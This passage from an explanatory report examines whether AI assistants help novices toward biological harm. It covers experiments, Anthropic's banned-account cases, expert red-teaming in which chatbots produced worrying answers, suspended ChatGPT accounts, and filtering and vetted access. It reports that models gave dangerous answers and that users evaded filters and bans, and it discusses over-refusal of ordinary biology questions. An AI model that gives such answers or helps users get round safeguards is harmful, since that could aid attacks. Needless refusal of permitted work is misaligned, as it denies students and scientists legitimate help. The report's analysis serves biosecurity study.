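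Experts don't necessarily gain more from an assistant overall. A beginner with no ideas of her own rises from zero to 10%, while the list adds little for a good baker if she has already thought of the sound suggestions. The example also assumes that experts judge ideas well, but in the follow-up by Si and colleagues, their ratings predicted the outcome poorly. However, those reviewers were judging methods that nobody had tried. A baker looking at a flat loaf has probably seen many others, so her judgement should be better.

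### Whether the assistant can do the choosing

A novice wouldn't need good judgement if the assistant could rank its own suggestions as well as the good baker does. A beginner who followed its advice would then succeed about as often as the baker. Her own opinions might even make her do worse, as they seem to have done in the desk study by Zhang and colleagues.

Agents already do some of this. In the enzyme search, they narrowed the thousands of candidates themselves. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets with minimal human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs succeeded overall, though the rate ranged from zero for some targets to 90% for others. Anthropic expects expert protein designers would get better results but doesn't report a comparison.

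Protein design suits this approach because a laboratory can check many designs at once and get a clear answer for each. Ideas are harder to rank when only a long experiment can check them. In the 2024 study, the agent's ranking system was given pairs of conference papers, one accepted and one rejected, and picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the study's own ideas, the best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so no judge could have done very well.

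Si and colleagues also had one of the researchers choose from the agent's ideas by hand. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the agent's, and his selection had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the agent's selection.

Asking a second model for its opinion may not help much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If the five agents in LabBench had failed independently, all of them would have missed about 15% of the criteria:

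$$0.592 \times 0.595 \times 0.704 \times 0.718 \times 0.816 \approx 0.15$$

All five missed 45%. A novice who finds that several assistants agree may therefore be overconfident.

Still, this weakness may not last. The hint about causes and bystanders is a general rule with no biology in it, which a textbook could teach or a developer could build into a model. Some of the other hints concerned a particular measurement and would be harder to supply in advance. If developers can get models to apply general rules unprompted, people who couldn't have chosen for themselves will gain the most, and experts will lose part of their advantage.

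### How little of this evidence concerns novices

Everyone who wrote, reviewed or carried out ideas in the two studies by Si and colleagues was a researcher. Biomni's users are trained scientists, experienced biologists directed the enzyme search, and LabBench has no human user. Anthropic's creative biology trial for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use novices either. Experts who probe a model and report that it produced a good idea unprompted were able to recognize that the idea was good.

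These studies therefore can't show how often an assistant gives a novice an idea she would not have had, or what she does with it. Assistants very likely introduce novices to things they had never heard of, since the models can draw on far more information than any beginner. Whether novices then pick the ideas that work is mostly a guess.

How much an assistant adds to a novice's ideas is now a guess, but an experiment could measure it. Researchers could give beginners and experts the same harmless problem and ask for their ideas, first alone and then with an assistant. They could then show everyone the same list of suggestions, add the assistant's ranking for a random half of the participants, and ask each person to choose from the list. The first part would measure how many ideas the assistant adds, and the second would measure how much its ranking makes up for a lack of judgement.

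## Records of real use and expert probing

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the participants and set the task. Two other kinds of evidence are companies' records of what people ask their assistants and conversations in which experts try to get dangerous answers. They show that people ask about dangerous biology and that experts consider some of the answers accurate. But neither measures what anyone learned, and the best-documented users were trained scientists.

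### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons, but one part describes five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

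The people in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. They had used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, and some had tried to hide what their research was for. Anthropic banned their accounts but withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* treats the scientists' purpose as settled, although it quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

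A vaccine project and a weapons project can involve the same experiments, so even a complete record of someone's messages may not show what the work is for. The person doing it may not know either. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

The amount of help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but could use only two of the weakest models because filters blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic examined the exchanges and judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. In another case, the much newer Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

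These estimates of uplift have no comparison group. The scientist with the grant application might have written an equally good one in two weeks without Claude, in which case Claude saved time but added no ability. A novice could have obtained the same document, far beyond what she could have written herself, but she would have had no laboratory for the work and little idea whether the design was sound.

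In the last two cases, scientists were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, often with a stated medical goal. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through. The company says this was by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

The lack of novices among the five cases is weak evidence that novices don't try. Anthropic chose the most notable activity it had found, and a beginner who openly asks for something forbidden and gets a refusal would not be notable. The company also says open malice often suggests an unsophisticated user.

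When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that the five cases show that scientists linked to such states want American models enough to evade the rules, often knowing that their work is dual-use. It does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse. This is a fair reading, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the conversations.

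### Experts who test chatbots

AI companies also hire experts to look for dangerous answers before they release a product. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation from April, describes one such expert, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman. A chatbot's answers disturbed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. It struck him most that the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot.

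Unprompted advice could matter a lot to novices, who often don't know what to ask. But the chatbot was responding to a microbiologist, whose questions presumably contained a lot of useful detail. It might give a beginner less unprompted advice, or advice the beginner couldn't recognise as important.

Relman and other experts described their tests to the newspaper, and some shared transcripts. Reporters showed the transcripts, more than a dozen in total, to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought that some of the chats could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could manage the laboratory work and was more concerned about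 experienced people using AI.

An anonymous scientist received 8,000 words of instructions from Google's Deep Research. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. How much they would help depends on the reader's expertise, because a novice usually can't correct the mistakes along the way as an expert can.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that producing plausible text is very different from giving someone what they would need to act. Google added that some of the chats came from an earlier model and contained only public information, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. The article also cites a recent report in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading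 models at refusing high-risk questions.

The Active Site trial supports Sanderford's distinction, at least for models from 2025. But her reply and Google's are separate defences. An answer that lacks essential detail doesn't help a novice, whatever its source, but a complete answer may help even if the information is public, because the novice might not have found it alone. Readers can't judge either claim, because the newspaper withheld the details for fear of inspiring an attack.

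It is also unclear how typical the chats are. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who shared several of them, has warned about these dangers for years and wants to draw attention to them. An expert could send The New York Times the same 12 bad transcripts after trying 15 conversations or 1,000. The chatbot's safeguards would be poor in the first case and much better in the second. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article acknowledges.

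Searching for the worst answers is still a sensible way to find faults, because a single bad answer shows that a safeguard can fail. Esvelt, who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that companies can't fix a problem that no expert has warned them about.

### The suspended ChatGPT accounts

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a summary in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). As far as anyone knows, none of them had been assigned to test it. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The newspaper described the instructions as patient and suited to a high-school student.

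The summaries give different periods for the requests. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onward, which spreads the same number of people over about a year.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities. It said it reports users to the police when it considers a danger credible and real. Herald Business notes that no American law requires companies to report such questions. The decision may have been harder to defend in one case, since Mediafax's account of the *WSJ* report mentions a user who said something about killing their parents. OpenAI had only the text and the account details. That is a reason to be cautious about accusing people, but also to let someone with more information investigate.

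OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. A spokesperson said that its safeguards had become significantly stronger. According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

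The users in these accounts are probably closer to novices than those in Anthropic's cases, because they include members of the general public. But the summaries don't show how much biology the users knew, how many were merely curious, or whether some were testing the safeguards. Mediafax reports that this was unclear even to people familiar with similar exchanges with Claude, Gemini and Grok. Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implies that the ChatGPT requests were genuine.

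### From a transcript to a novice's understanding

The "hundreds" are only the people whom OpenAI detected or otherwise learned about, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people ask. If there were 300 of them and OpenAI noticed half of all such users, the true number would be 600. If it noticed one in 20, the number would be 6,000. The published accounts don't give the detection rate or the number of people who used ChatGPT in the same period, so we can't work out the total or the share of users who ask.

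The records also don't show what the same people would have learned from the web. Pearl suggests that, for now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models. OpenAI made a similar argument about a doctor in India whom police arrested in August 2025 and accused of preparing an attack. An investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches that used AI. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information that was already online.

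This may be true of that case, but novices in the desk study by Zhang and colleagues did much worse with the web alone than with LLMs, which is a reason not to assume it's true in general. The study's questions differed from those the suspended users and the Indian doctor asked, so its result can't be applied directly to theirs.

It is even harder to judge from a transcript whether a user could act on an answer. The high-school reading level of the ChatGPT instructions doesn't show how easy they are to carry out. Police arrested the doctor before any attack, so his case doesn't show whether the advice would have been enough even for someone with his medical training.

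An expert who calls an answer dangerous is predicting what a reader could do with it, and can overestimate or underestimate the danger. People who know a procedure well tend to fill in missing steps without noticing, so they may think an answer is more complete than a beginner would find it. They may also dismiss a simple explanation that would help a beginner a great deal. The virologists' overly high forecasts for the Active Site trial suggest that the first mistake is common.

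Companies could learn more from the conversations they already have by looking for signs that a user's understanding has grown. Suppose a pupil first asks only why the balloon on her bottle of yeast is limp. A week later, she asks whether the second bottle, the one without sugar, should have used the same yeast. Her second question shows that she now understands what a comparison is for. Reviewers could also look for users who start to catch the assistant's mistakes. It would still be unclear how much the assistant had taught the pupil, since she might have watched videos in the meantime, but the review would at least assess her understanding as well as the quality of the answers. None of the published accounts attempts this for novices.

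### Filters, account review and vetted access

Providers respond to dangerous requests in three main ways: models refuse some, separate filters block others, and staff then review suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes this review in general terms. Investigators work out what a user was doing and, where possible, who it was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Some companies also give approved researchers access that the public doesn't get.

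Filters need a human review behind them because dangerous users are rare. Imagine a service with 10 million users, 100 of whom intend harm. A very good filter flags 95% of those 100 and only 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 95 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the share of flagged users who intend harm is

$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

If the service banned everyone the filter flagged, more than 99% of the people it banned would be innocent. Many of them would be biology students and scientists, because they ask the questions that most resemble dangerous ones.

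In 2025, Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 covered only a narrow set of weapons-related tasks. The company later decided it could no longer be sure its stronger models were safe for dual-use research, and released Claude Fable 5 with much broader restrictions. These blocked many ordinary biology questions, according to Hindustan Times, until an update in August 2026 reduced the false blocks by about 85%. In the invented example, a reduction of that size would cut the number of harmless people flagged from 10,000 to 1,500. Even if the filter still caught all 95 dangerous users, they would make up only about 6% of those flagged.

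Sanderford told the New York Times that Anthropic accepts some unnecessary refusals out of caution. A refusal harms a student less than an attack would harm its victims, but refusals affect many people every day, and they may stop a beginner from learning harmless biology that she can't easily learn elsewhere. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that the technology has "tremendous upside". Esvelt, by contrast, wants companies to withhold a wider range of biological information from the public and share it only with approved users.

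Several companies have gone part of the way toward this. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic began to give vetted life-science professionals more access in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April, and in May it started a programme for vetted developers who build pandemic preparedness tools. It also offers $50,000 to approved testers who can defeat its biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* describes a programme that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs started in July to prevent misuse of their models and help others detect and respond to outbreaks.

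Anthropic argues that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities, because a filter can't detect a user's intent. It wants to judge who is legitimate from information about their accounts and institutions. This would suit a researcher at a well-known university, but a school pupil, a hobbyist or a student at a small college may have nobody to vouch for them. The novices who would gain most from an assistant's explanations could therefore be the last to get access to its best ones.

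Affiliation with a credible institution also doesn't guarantee that the work is benign. One of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases appeared to work at such an institution, yet the purpose of the work was still uncertain. Vetting can keep most novices away from the most sensitive help, but it protects less well when the institution itself is the concern.

Anthropic banned the operators of one service in May 2026, but they regained access within days. Some users turn to another company's model when Claude refuses. Anthropic's records then show a successful block, even if the person got the answer elsewhere. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the models' safeguards to a flimsy wooden fence.

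Pearl points out that smaller models can learn from the leading ones and that developers often release them for anyone to run. He guesses that an uncensored equivalent of the models that alarmed the American government in 2026 could be perhaps two years away. If so, filters and vetting mainly delay access to these capabilities.

Some protection doesn't depend on the assistant. Hindustan Times describes an open letter in which AI executives and scientists urge the US government to require companies that make synthetic DNA to check both orders and customers. As of autumn 2026, no such law had passed. These checks would apply only when someone places an order, so they wouldn't stop a student from asking an assistant how DNA works.

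### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the first of its kind in the world. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's description, says the lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments; they do not include measuring what novices learn from AI assistants.

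The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing power, credits for its models and access to its most capable ones, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will also take part. Because the companies are contributing largely in kind, the lab will depend on them for some of its tools. This could make it awkward for the lab to criticise their models, but it may also let the lab's scientists use versions the public can't get.

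Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. The same package includes £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the sums are in pounds, not euros), calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the latest models. The institute already tests models on questions worded as a novice might ask them, so its share of the money seems more likely than the lab's to pay for new evidence about novices.
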